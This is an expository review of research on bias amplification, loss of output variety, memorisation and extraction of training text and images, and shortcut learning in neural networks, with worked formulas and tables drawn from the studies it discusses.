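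In *Generating the Modal Worker*, the largest of these audits, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models write more than 1.5 million profiles of imaginary workers in 41 occupations. They measured how skewed the gender split was within each occupation separately from which gender was more common. The median share of the more common gender within an occupation was 100% for DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, 99% for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini 2.5. Each request was independent and used the default settings, under which language models normally draw their words at random, so the probabilities themselves must have been very skewed.

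In 27 of the 164 pairs of model and occupation, however, the majority was the opposite of the real one, which amplification of existing majorities cannot explain. Women are 23% of American chefs, yet all four models wrote mostly about female chefs. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20% in the workforce. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that safety measures overcorrected. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found a similar tilt in stories, where women made up more than 80% of the characters in 35 of 106 occupations and men did so in only five. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), which tested image generators, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image mostly drew women and GPT Image 1.5 mostly drew men from the same neutral prompts.

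*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) is one of the few recent studies to compare models with their actual training data, in this case speech-translation models. Both the models and the data leaned towards masculine forms overall, but the models did not follow the data term by term, so a word that was mostly feminine in training did not reliably come out feminine.

### Unequal speeds of learning

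The gap p − d can also open during training. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, built an image task in which they controlled the skew. They took standard sets of small pictures and labelled a random half of the object types positive and the other half negative. In one experiment, they inverted the colours of 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones. A network that classified pictures by inversion alone would be right 80% of the time, but it would call *every* inverted picture negative, when only 80% of them are. A network that recognised every object would call exactly 80% of the inverted pictures negative, as in the data.

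The networks began close to the first of these extremes. Early in training, they were accurate on pictures where inversion pointed to the right label and did badly on the rest. Amplification was strongest at this stage, fell as the networks learned to recognise the objects, and rose slightly at the end. When Hall and colleagues swapped the tasks, so that the networks had to report inversion and object type was the correlated cue, the networks weakened the association early in training.

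In another experiment they blended two photographs, one that determined the label and one that only tended to go with it. Amplification became positive once the second photograph was the more visible. Other conditions matter too:

- At intermediate levels of skew, the networks consistently amplified it. With no skew there was nothing to amplify, and with total skew there was no room.
- Very small networks amplified most, medium-sized ones least, and large ones somewhat more again.
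- Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also reduced it, probably because the networks fitted accidents of the sample and missed the general skew.

In these experiments, amplification depended mainly on whether the misleading cue was easier to learn than the right one, so it is not a fixed property of neural networks. A misleading cue that is easier to learn is called a shortcut.

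In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) gave an exact theory of unequal learning speeds for deep linear networks, a simplified case in which units pass on weighted sums without applying a non-linear function. Such a network can represent only what a single layer of weights could, so its depth affects only how it learns.

They assumed inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable, so the training data affect learning only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into independent modes. Each mode pairs one pattern of inputs with one pattern of outputs and has a strength s.

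For a single mode, let a be the weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer and b the weight from there to the output pattern. The network's own version of the association then has strength u = ab. With very small steps, gradient descent follows

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is the inverse of the step size. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other. If they start equal and small, with product u₀, then

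τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

and the solution is

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀).

This curve is S-shaped, with almost no change for a long time before the association appears quickly. The time needed is proportional to 1/s, apart from a slowly changing logarithm, so the network learns strong associations first. In a network with one layer of weights, the equation is instead τ du/dt = s − u, and every mode covers the same fraction of its distance to s in the same time.

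Take two modes with strengths 3 and 1, and let τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001.

| Time | Deep: strong mode | Deep: weak mode | Deep: ratio | Shallow: strong mode | Shallow: weak mode | Shallow: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 48 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 57 | 2.59 | 0.86 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 4 | 2.95 | 0.98 | 3 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.99 | 3 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 3 |

The shallow network keeps the proportions of the data throughout training. The deep one turns a ratio of 3 to 1 into 57 to 1 and later returns to 3 to 1, so stopping training at time 2 would leave a network that had learned the strong association and almost nothing of the weak one. The amplification becomes permanent if the hidden layer is too small. Saxe and colleagues show that a network with N hidden units ends up with only the N strongest modes. With one hidden unit, the network in the example would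 never learn the weak mode.

Here the phrase "correlation amplifier" is almost literally correct, at least for a while. The theory agrees with Hall's results on the early peak and the strong effect in small networks, but it does not fully explain those results. Inversion predicted the label less reliably than the object did, but a network could detect it with little computation, and a linear theory does not measure how much computation a feature takes to detect. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves when they trained a non-linear network on the same task, though they warn that the similarity probably depends on the problem.

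### Playing better than the training data

The critics' argument assumes that a system that only strengthens correlations can't do better than its sources. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption by training a transformer to predict the next move in transcripts of human chess games. They never taught the model to play well, yet it sometimes performed better than every player in its data. They also proved that the way the model selects moves can produce this effect.

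A setting called temperature controls how the program picks a move. If the model gives move i probability pᵢ, the program at temperature T plays that move with probability proportional to pᵢ^(1/T). At T = 1, it draws from the model's own probabilities. As T approaches 0, it almost always plays the most likely move.

Suppose the training games come from three players in equal numbers. Each player chooses the right move in two thirds of all positions, but each goes wrong in a different third, so two of the three play the right move in any position. A model that imitates them perfectly gives that move a probability of 2/3. At a sampling temperature of T = 1, the model is right two thirds of the time, as often as each player. At T = 0.5, the odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1, and it is right 80% of the time. At T = 0.25, they become 16 to 1, or 94%. Near zero, the model almost always plays the majority's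 move, which in this example is always the right one.

As in the cooking example, picking the most likely answer removes the minority from the output. Men are about a third of the cooks, and blunders are a third of the moves, but neither appears in the answers. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the minority answers were true.

The vote helps only if the players make different mistakes. If all three went wrong in the same third of positions, the majority would be wrong there too, and a low temperature would make the mistake more likely. The right move also has to be the most common one in enough of the positions that decide games, or the model will not outperform the best individual player. Many positions in a new game never occurred in the training games, so there are no votes to count for them. The network has to estimate how such players would vote, using what it learned from other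 positions.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this averaging out of errors "skill denoising". They distinguish it from skill selection, in which a model follows whichever source is competent on the question, and skill generalization, in which it goes beyond what any source knew. Using simulated experts with different areas of knowledge, they found that several kinds of diversity in the data help a model surpass its sources. The chess proof concerns low-temperature sampling, so it refutes the assumption that amplified imitation can't beat its sources, but it gives no reason to expect moves that none of the players would have considered.

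### Loss of variety

Many requests have no single right answer, and for these a sharper distribution only reduces variety. Preference training, the kind of reward training in which people choose between answers, seems to sharpen distributions much as a low temperature does. Part of the cause may be typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises 2025 work by another Zhang and colleagues, who found that human judges tend to favour answers that a base model gives a higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct.

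A short derivation shows what such a preference would do. A common form of preference training looks for the model that gets the highest average reward, minus a penalty β for moving away from the base model. The best solution gives answer y a probability proportional to p(y) e^(r(y)/β), where p(y) is the base model's probability and r(y) the reward. If the judges' taste adds α log p(y) to the reward and the answers are otherwise equally good, the result is proportional to

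p(y)^(1 + α/β).

This is the temperature formula with 1/T = 1 + α/β. If α = 2β, three equally good answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up with about 78%, 17% and 5%. More data from the same judges would not correct this skew, because the model would only learn their preferences more exactly.

Some measured effects are far stronger. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models were supposed to choose evenly among options, more than 94% of calls returned the same one. In some cases the favourite was ahead by more than 14 units on the natural-log scale, which is odds of over a million to one. Doubling the temperature would still leave odds of more than a thousand to one. Yet the same models can write out the distribution they fail to sample from, so they do have the information. Verbalized Sampling uses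 this ability by asking a model to list options with their probabilities.

It is less clear which stage of training is responsible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After preference training, for 40% to 79% of the questions in one test, all the answers meant the same thing. But that test asks factual questions, for which agreement is not obviously a defect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse* reports that in some model families the largest drop in variety comes from training on example answers, and that models can also be more varied than the human texts they should match.

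Some of the sameness in a model's output may be repetition of its later training data. *Character-Name Concentration* also describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters named Elias to 3,053 stories used after its initial training. Comparing the output only with the original web text would have made this repetition look like amplification.

The best-known warning about uniform output is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which argues that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined three of its main results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The original paper's leading example was that answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters, but four kinds of analysis contradicted this. The original paper also used answers to *unrelated*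 prompts as its baseline for similarity, although any two answers to the same prompt will resemble each other to some extent. With a stricter baseline, a smaller effect remained. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, although the original paper had suggested that this would require changes in training. They do not claim to have settled whether the Hivemind is real.

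## Repetition of training text and images

A model that keeps returning to lighthouses and men named Elias repeats something from its training stories, even if it never copies a sentence. Repetition can take several forms:

- In verbatim reproduction, the output matches a long passage of the training data token for token.
- In near-copying, a few tokens differ, for example a comma or a British spelling.
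- Reuse of short word sequences, such as "at the end of the", is something every writer of English does.
- Reuse of a pattern with new content keeps a form and changes the words, as a new limerick does.

Copying long passages exactly or almost exactly is evidence that a network has memorised, or stored, particular training examples. The image of a parrot stitching sequences together best fits the reuse of short sequences. A network that generalises has to reuse patterns with new content, which is repetition only in the sense that every grammatical sentence repeats the grammar.

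### How much text comes out word for word

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues first showed that such models can repeat their training text. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, write a lot of text, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and confirmed that about 600 were in the training data. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses. Carlini's group later found that larger models reproduce more of their training text. A passage is also more likely to be reproduced if the training data contain many copies of it, or if the prompt quotes more of the text before it.

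In the usual test, researchers take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50 as a prompt and compare its continuation with the other 50. Older studies looked only at the most likely continuation. Newer ones calculate the probability of the true continuation,

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀,

where pₜ is the probability that the model gives to the t-th true token after everything before it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.001. This is a demanding threshold. A model that gave every token a probability of 0.8 would miss it by a factor of about 70, and the average per token (the geometric mean) has to be at least 0.87.

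The two tests can disagree. Llama 1 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, gives the true continuation of one passage in *The Great Gatsby* a probability of 0.143, so it would reproduce the passage about one time in seven. But its most likely continuation differs slightly from the book, so the older test would find no copying. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), the source of this example, also counts continuations that differ from the original by at most five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. There are far too many of these to check one by one, so the paper's program builds continuations token by token, keeps the 20 most probable at each step, and adds up the probabilities of those that end up close to the original. For the *Gatsby* passage, this gives a lower bound of 0.716.

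They applied these measures to 10,000 passages from Wikipedia, using OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public.

| What counts as copying | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| The most likely continuation is exact | 0.61% |
| The exact text has a probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% |
| The most likely continuation is within five edits | 1.62% |
| All continuations found within five edits have a total probability of at least 0.001 | 2.57% |

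The share of passages counted as copied is four times as high under the broadest measure as under the narrowest, but still below 3%. It depends heavily on the text and the model. For *The Great Gatsby*, the number of extractable passages rose from 240 with the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 to 4,324, more than a third of the book's passages, with the 70-billion-weight version. Many near-copies differ from the book only in spelling or punctuation, perhaps because the training data included several editions.

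### Copied or merely predictable

A model can also produce the true continuation of a text because it is easy to guess. Anyone who knows English can complete "the United States of", so completing it is not evidence that a model has stored a particular document. To distinguish memorization from guessing, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares training text with similar text that the model cannot have seen.

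Researchers took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated before the end of OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after it. When the endings were ten tokens long, the model reproduced 7.54% of the earlier passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent copying could be expected from prediction alone. With endings of 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% was a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

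The comparison also shows that some tests can't establish that a model memorized a text. One published method searches for a short prompt, often gibberish, that makes a model produce a given sentence. It can make Llama 2 13B produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous remark about the shots you don't take. But Cooper and colleagues also got the model to produce something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in the 2026 NBA finals, which it couldn't have memorized because its training had ended years earlier.

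If the training data are secret, researchers must rely on weaker evidence. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, made small changes to the prompts in 19 sets of programming problems and measured how suddenly eight models' answers got worse. They assume that a memorised answer breaks down abruptly, while a general skill declines gradually. One model, StarCoder, was very sensitive on some problem sets. On CVEFixes, a set of security flaws that many researchers suspected models had memorised, all eight models were stable. But a model may also fail on an altered problem because it never learned enough about that kind of problem, and a model that has memorised an answer may still produce it when the question is slightly altered.

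### Whole books

How much a model memorises varies widely between works, which an average over a corpus doesn't show. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 titles from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several companies used for training. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages in Books3 on average, but passages extractable from the model covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey that was also in the training data, no tested model reached 0.5% coverage at thresholds of 0.01 and above.

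Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the whole *Harry Potter* novel without being fed half the book. A short program gave it the opening words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue its own output. The resulting text had a similarity to the original of 0.992 on a scale up to 1. Otherwise, the program only supplied the next chapter heading when the model stopped at the end of a chapter.

In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) tried a similar procedure with the opening of *Sandman Slim*. The model wrote a plausible story that did not follow the book, but it correctly named the hero, James Stark, and his nickname, neither of which was in the prompt. A model can therefore keep specific facts from a text without keeping its sentences.

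Models memorise some books more than others partly because popular books exist in many copies and people often quote them on the web. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only widely quoted passages in a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, such as lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. Repeated text can't explain all of the variation, though, because models of similar size from different companies memorised very different amounts of the same books. The reasons for this are not fully understood.

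The matched comparison can detect much weaker memorisation. Cooper and colleagues paired books from the training data with later books by the same authors. After they removed quotations from older works, Llama 3.1 70B assigned the most predictable 50-token passage in each later book a probability between about 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. They counted a passage from the older book as memorised if its probability was higher than the maximum for the paired later book. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing of a thriller called *Killer Instinct*.

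Most of this would never appear in practice. To have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, a user making a thousand attempts per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* comes out verbatim. This smaller figure is the relevant one for a claim about what networks output. The larger figure shows that the weights contain information about the exact wording beyond what the author's style and subject explain.

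For the unseen books, a probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens is an average of about 0.38 per token, in a vocabulary of roughly 128,000. These are the most predictable passages in their books, but a system that could only replay stored text would have no basis for such predictions.

### How much the weights can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, estimated the capacity of language models by training them on random strings. Random strings have no regularities, so a model must have stored whatever it can predict about them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Lemley and Cooper warn against treating this as a general figure, since it comes from small models trained under special conditions, but it is still useful for rough calculations.

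At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights can hold 252 billion bits, or about 32 gigabytes. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so a model of this size would have 0.017 bits of capacity per training token. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits, so without compression the model could store about 15 billion tokens, a thousandth of the corpus.

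If a good predictor compressed the text to 2.5 bits per token, the model could store about 100 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the corpus, ignoring the space that the predictor itself takes up. Even if training could use all 16 bits in which computers commonly store a weight, the share would be only 3%. Most of the corpus therefore cannot be in the weights verbatim, whatever the exact capacity.

However, 15 billion tokens is equivalent to 150,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each, so a model could store *Harry Potter* verbatim even though verbatim storage can't be a general explanation of what language models do. Limited capacity may also explain why models are more likely to memorize repeated text. A passage that occurs a thousand times in the corpus takes up space only once, and storing it lowers the loss on all thousand copies.

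Lemley and Cooper report that earlier estimates of the share of training sequences that models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the model, the data and the method. They also discuss the writer Ted Chiang's description of ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG (an image file that saves space by losing detail) of the web. Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann had earlier added to this comparison that some parts of the picture are perfectly sharp.

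Morris and colleagues also reported that models memorise until they are full and only then begin to generalise. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, found the opposite order using an artificial language that let them separate memorisation from generalisation exactly. The language had 60 words in six categories of ten. Each sentence had six words, one from each category, in one of two permitted orders.

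A model that has learned nothing gives each word a probability of 1/60, so a sentence takes 6 log₂ 60 = 35.4 bits to encode. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but not which sentences were in training, spreads its probability evenly over all 2 × 10⁶ grammatical sentences, so each takes log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.9 bits. If a training sentence takes fewer than 20.9 bits, the model must have stored something specific about the training sentences.

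Early in training, the loss on training and held-out sentences fell together towards 20.9 bits. The smallest model stayed close to that level. In larger models, the loss on training sentences later dropped below it while the loss on held-out sentences rose, so these models were memorising at the expense of the grammar. This shows that a network doesn't have to fill its memory before it can generalise. The result doesn't establish what happens in general, because Wang and colleagues trained tiny models on a small language for up to a million steps, whereas Morris and colleagues compared datasets of different sizes. In some other tasks, networks memorise first and learn the rule much later, an effect known as grokking.

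### Predictions from short word sequences

A network might avoid copying long passages and still do little more than join familiar phrases. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. A program that predicts from n-grams counts which token most often followed the last few tokens, such as "once upon a", in the training data.

Timothy Nguyen's *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) compares the predictions of transformers with those of rules built from such counts in the same training text, including rules that ignore some of the preceding words. The transformer's top prediction matched that of a rule in 79% of cases for simple children's stories and 68% for Wikipedia.

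This supports the critics, since short word sequences account for most single predictions. But Nguyen already knew the transformer's prediction for each context and selected the rule that came closest to it. The result shows that some simple count would usually have given the same answer, but not how a program could tell which count to use. The mismatches also add up over a longer text. If each token matched with a probability of 0.68, independently of the others, all of the next 20 tokens would match only about once in 2,200 attempts.

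Other researchers have searched the training data directly for sequences that models generated. People reuse phrases too, so the models' output should be compared with human writing. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Do Language Models Copy from Their Training Data?*, found that models were less original than people in small-scale structure, such as which words go together, but at least as original in the structure of whole sentences. In rare cases, a model copied passages of more than 1,000 words.

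Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, found that sequences of more than four tokens were less often new in model output than in human text, and shorter sequences were more often new. Larger models produced less new text, as did models restricted to their more probable tokens. The decision rule that turned 66% into 84% in the cooking photographs therefore also affects how much a language model copies.

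Language models use familiar wording more than people do. But the novelty of a sequence does not by itself show whether a model has generalised or copied, since random words would be even more novel and a model can produce a familiar sequence without copying it.

### From copying to new images

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures and the network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and has the network remove it in many small steps.

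If the network did this perfectly for its training images, it could only copy. Let z be a noisy picture, x₁, x₂, … the training images and σ the strength of the noise. The guess with the lowest average squared error is a weighted average of the training images, in which image i has a weight proportional to

e^(−|z − xᵢ|² / 2σ²).

Suppose one training image is closer to z than another, and their squared distances from z differ by 2. At σ = 1, the closer image has 2.7 times the weight of the other. At σ = 0.1, it has e¹⁰⁰ times the weight, so the average is practically a copy of the closer image. Since the noise shrinks towards zero, the process ends at a training image. A diffusion model can make new images only because its network does not reach the lowest possible training loss.

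How much diffusion models copy their training images depends on the amount of data. In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on separate sets of face photographs. When the sets were small, each network reproduced photographs from its own set. With 100,000 photographs in each set, the two networks turned the same starting noise into nearly the same face, which was not a copy of any training photograph. Because the sets had no photographs in common, both networks must have learned something that the two sets shared. This is among the clearest evidence against the view that networks only replay examples, though it does not show how deep the shared regularities are.

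Simple tests for novelty can miss a stage between copying and generalising. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) compared each generated picture with the nearest training image and with the nearest other generated picture. As the training set grew, copies became rarer, and for a while the model repeatedly produced some pictures that were unlike any training image. With still more data, these also became rarer, and most pictures resembled neither training images nor other outputs. Networks with more weights needed more data to move from copying to generalising, as one would expect if copying depends on capacity.

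Pham shows the same sequence in two dimensions, with training points on a circle. A model trained on two points returns those points. A model trained on nine also produces a few points that were not in its training data. When a model is trained on a thousand, its outputs spread around the whole circle.

Large image generators have even less room for copies than language models. Lemley and Cooper quote Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, as saying that Stable Diffusion turned 2 billion images, totaling 100 terabytes, into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, compared with an average of 50,000 in the originals. Yet in 2023 Carlini and colleagues extracted near-exact copies of about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion by generating 175 million pictures from the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated ones. As with books, copying was rare overall and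 occurred mostly with repeated material.

*An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains how these models can produce new images. In the convolutional networks it studies, each output pixel depends only on a limited neighbourhood, and the same weights apply at every position. Such a network can't compare the whole noisy picture with whole training images. At best, it can move each neighbourhood closer to similar patches from anywhere in any training image. One part of the picture may then resemble one training image while the part beside it resembles another, producing a patchwork that is locally consistent.

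From these two restrictions, Kamb and Ganguli calculated which picture a network should produce from a given starting noise, without training one. On several standard sets of small images, the calculated pictures closely matched those from trained networks, with a median r² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.9 or higher. The calculation also explains why image generators sometimes draw too many fingers: each finger is correct locally, but no part of the process keeps track of the total.

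Here "stitching together" describes the mechanism almost exactly. Stitching can also produce pictures that nobody has made before, because the number of possible patchworks grows exponentially with the number of patches. The account fits less well for the many current generators that also use attention, which connects distant parts of an image. It is probably compatible with the matching faces, since two sets of 100,000 photographs contain very similar small patches.

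### Why storing rare examples can improve accuracy

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) argues that a learner may have to memorise some of its training data to generalise as well as possible, because many kinds of data have a long tail of cases that are individually rare but common as a group.

Suppose that a program must name dog breeds and has 10,000 training photographs. Half of all dogs belong to common breeds. The other half are spread over 5,000 rare breeds, each with a frequency of α = 1/10,000. The probability that a particular rare breed appears exactly once among n photographs is

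nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is about 0.37 here. Around 1,840 breeds therefore have a single photograph, and together they make up 18.4% of the dogs the program will meet later. If it ignores single examples as possible flukes, it will get most of those dogs wrong.

Some examples that appear only once are flukes, such as a mislabelled photograph or a breed so rare that it will never turn up again. The learner can't distinguish these from useful ones by seeing one example of each, so it does best to store them all, including the useless ones. Storing these single examples would help little if the data had no long tail.

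Feldman defines memorisation more narrowly than the ability to recite a text. A network has memorised an example if it labels it correctly when the example was in its training data but would probably mislabel it otherwise. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang measured this in 2020 by training thousands of image classifiers on random parts of standard datasets. Removing the memorised examples reduced accuracy on new images more than removing the same number at random. A memorised photograph often helped the network classify one or a few test images that looked very similar to it.

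In *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) constructed prediction tasks for which they proved that any sufficiently accurate learner, whatever its method, must keep almost all the information in many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task. Storing examples on such tasks is therefore no sign that a network has failed to generalise.

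## Surface statistics and shortcuts

A network can also do well on new examples without learning what they are about. The best evidence for the critics comes from networks that pass an in-distribution test but fail when an experimenter changes something that should make no difference.

Surface statistics are regularities in the raw input, such as pixel textures or word sequences, that a network can use without representing what the input is about. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer in the training distribution and fails outside it. Many, but not all, shortcuts are surface statistics. For example, a network must recognise a dog to use the fact that dogs have four legs, so this fact is not a surface statistic. But it is a shortcut if the task is to count the legs in a picture.

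The usual textbook example is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. People mostly photograph cows on grass and camels on sand, so a network can classify most pictures correctly from the ground alone. A network that does this will misclassify a cow on a beach as a camel.

### What "spurious" means

Researchers often call such a cue a spurious correlation. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, either because it arises by chance or because a third variable causes both quantities. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, reviewed 200 papers, 65 of them in depth, and found that machine-learning researchers rarely deal with causes directly. These researchers call a correlation spurious for four other reasons: it is irrelevant to the task, it does not hold for new data, a person would not use it, or it does harm.

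Critics can object to a network's reliance on a correlation for two reasons. The correlation may be unstable and disappear in another setting, or it may be unwanted because the developer intended a different solution. Neither is the same as being non-causal. The tides and the brightness of the night sky are correlated because the moon affects both. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, but the correlation is stable, so one could predict tides from the sky's brightness fairly well. Mentions of minority groups in online comments are also stably correlated with abuse, but a filter that relies on this correlation will block harmless comments in which people mention their own identity.

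The claim that networks fail on unfamiliar cases is a claim that they rely on unstable correlations, which hold in some settings but not others. A network that recognises cats by their fur may work differently from a person, but that alone doesn't make it unreliable. Bell and Wang point out that all correlations would count as spurious if they had to hold in every possible setting. Calling a correlation unstable is therefore informative only if the researcher specifies the settings.

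### Photographs with some frequencies removed

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, wanted to explain why convolutional networks classified new photographs very accurately, yet could give a wrong label with high confidence after tiny changes that a person would hardly notice. They suspected that training and test photographs share many superficial cues, and that a network can use these cues to generalise from one set to the other.

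To test this, they needed to change the surface statistics of pictures without changing what the pictures show. They used the Fourier transform, which splits a picture into waves of light and dark. Low-frequency waves carry the broad areas, and high-frequency waves carry the fine detail. In natural images, a wave's power is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its frequency, so a picture can lose many of its high-frequency waves and still be recognisable.

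Jo and Bengio made two altered copies of each dataset. For the low-frequency copy, they removed all waves above a cutoff frequency. For the randomly filtered copy, they chose waves at random, each with a 10% probability, and removed the same ones from every picture. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each colour channel has 1,024 waves. The cutoff keeps 377, or 37%. For SVHN, a set of photographed digits, it keeps only 61, or 6%. Jo and Bengio printed sample pictures to show that the objects remain recognisable, but they did not measure how accurately people recognise them.

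They then trained a network on each version and tested it on all of them. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10 for a network with 200 layers:

| Trained on | Tested on originals | Tested on low-frequency copies | Tested on randomly filtered copies | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% | 18.2 |
| Low-frequency copies | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% | 10.7 |
| Randomly filtered copies | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% | 28.3 |
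| All three versions | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% | 1.9 |

The pattern on SVHN was similar, with gaps of up to 7.9 points. More layers hardly helped, as the gap for the randomly filtered copies was 28.3 points with both 92 and 200 layers.

Jo and Bengio conclude that convolutional networks tend to learn surface regularities instead of abstract concepts. The gaps in accuracy are good evidence that the networks relied partly on fine detail that people don't need to recognize the pictures. They are weaker evidence that the networks had learned nothing else, because a network trained on the originals still labelled about 77% of the low-frequency pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

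The last row of the table complicates their conclusion. A network of the same design, trained on all three versions, did nearly as well on each test as the best network for that test. Jo and Bengio doubt that this network had learned what the objects are. They think the network more likely became superficially robust to these particular filters, and that some other alteration would open a new gap. That is plausible, but they did not test another alteration. They also warn against comparing the networks with people, who have seen objects in a far greater range of lighting and viewpoints.

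### Word overlap and sentence form

Text contains similar cues. In one common test, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, is about models that use simple heuristics, such as treating shared words as a sign that the second sentence follows. "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other. If the second sentence does follow in most of a dataset's overlapping pairs, a model can score well without using word order.

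*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied a less obvious cue, the grammatical form of a sentence. In its opening example, a model correctly answers "France" to the question "Where is Paris located?" The model gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with a similar sequence of parts of speech.

In a controlled test, researchers further trained three sizes of the language model OLMo 2 on about 21,600 factual statements from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, had its own sentence form. The researchers then asked for the same facts in the usual form and in a form that belonged to another kind of fact. The largest model's accuracy was 94% in the usual form and 40% in the other, and the smaller models lost 51 and 41 points. When the researchers kept the usual form but replaced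 key words with their opposites, the largest model still gave the original answer 93% of the time.

The sentence form was not enough by itself, however. When Shaib and colleagues filled it with random words of the right grammatical type, accuracy fell to between 13% and 24%, so the Paris example is not typical of this experiment. Their design also made the form unusually useful to the model. To avoid other hints, they worded every statement neutrally, to say only that one thing was associated with another. The form was then nearly the only sign of whether the model should name a country or, say, a founder, so using it was the best thing the model could learn from such data.

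Shaib and colleagues also tested models that they had not trained themselves. When GPT-4o judged whether short messages were positive or negative, its accuracy on reworded instructions fell from 69% in familiar forms to 36% in others. But they counted a form as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and this sorting would produce some difference even if grammar played no role. They call the GPT-4o results speculative because they could not confirm what the model was trained on. They did not test models that reason at length before answering.

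### Dogs with five legs

Much larger models also rely on what is usual. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested models that accept both images and text on pictures of familiar things with one detail changed: birds with three legs, dogs with five, an Adidas logo with four stripes, a flag with an extra star. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

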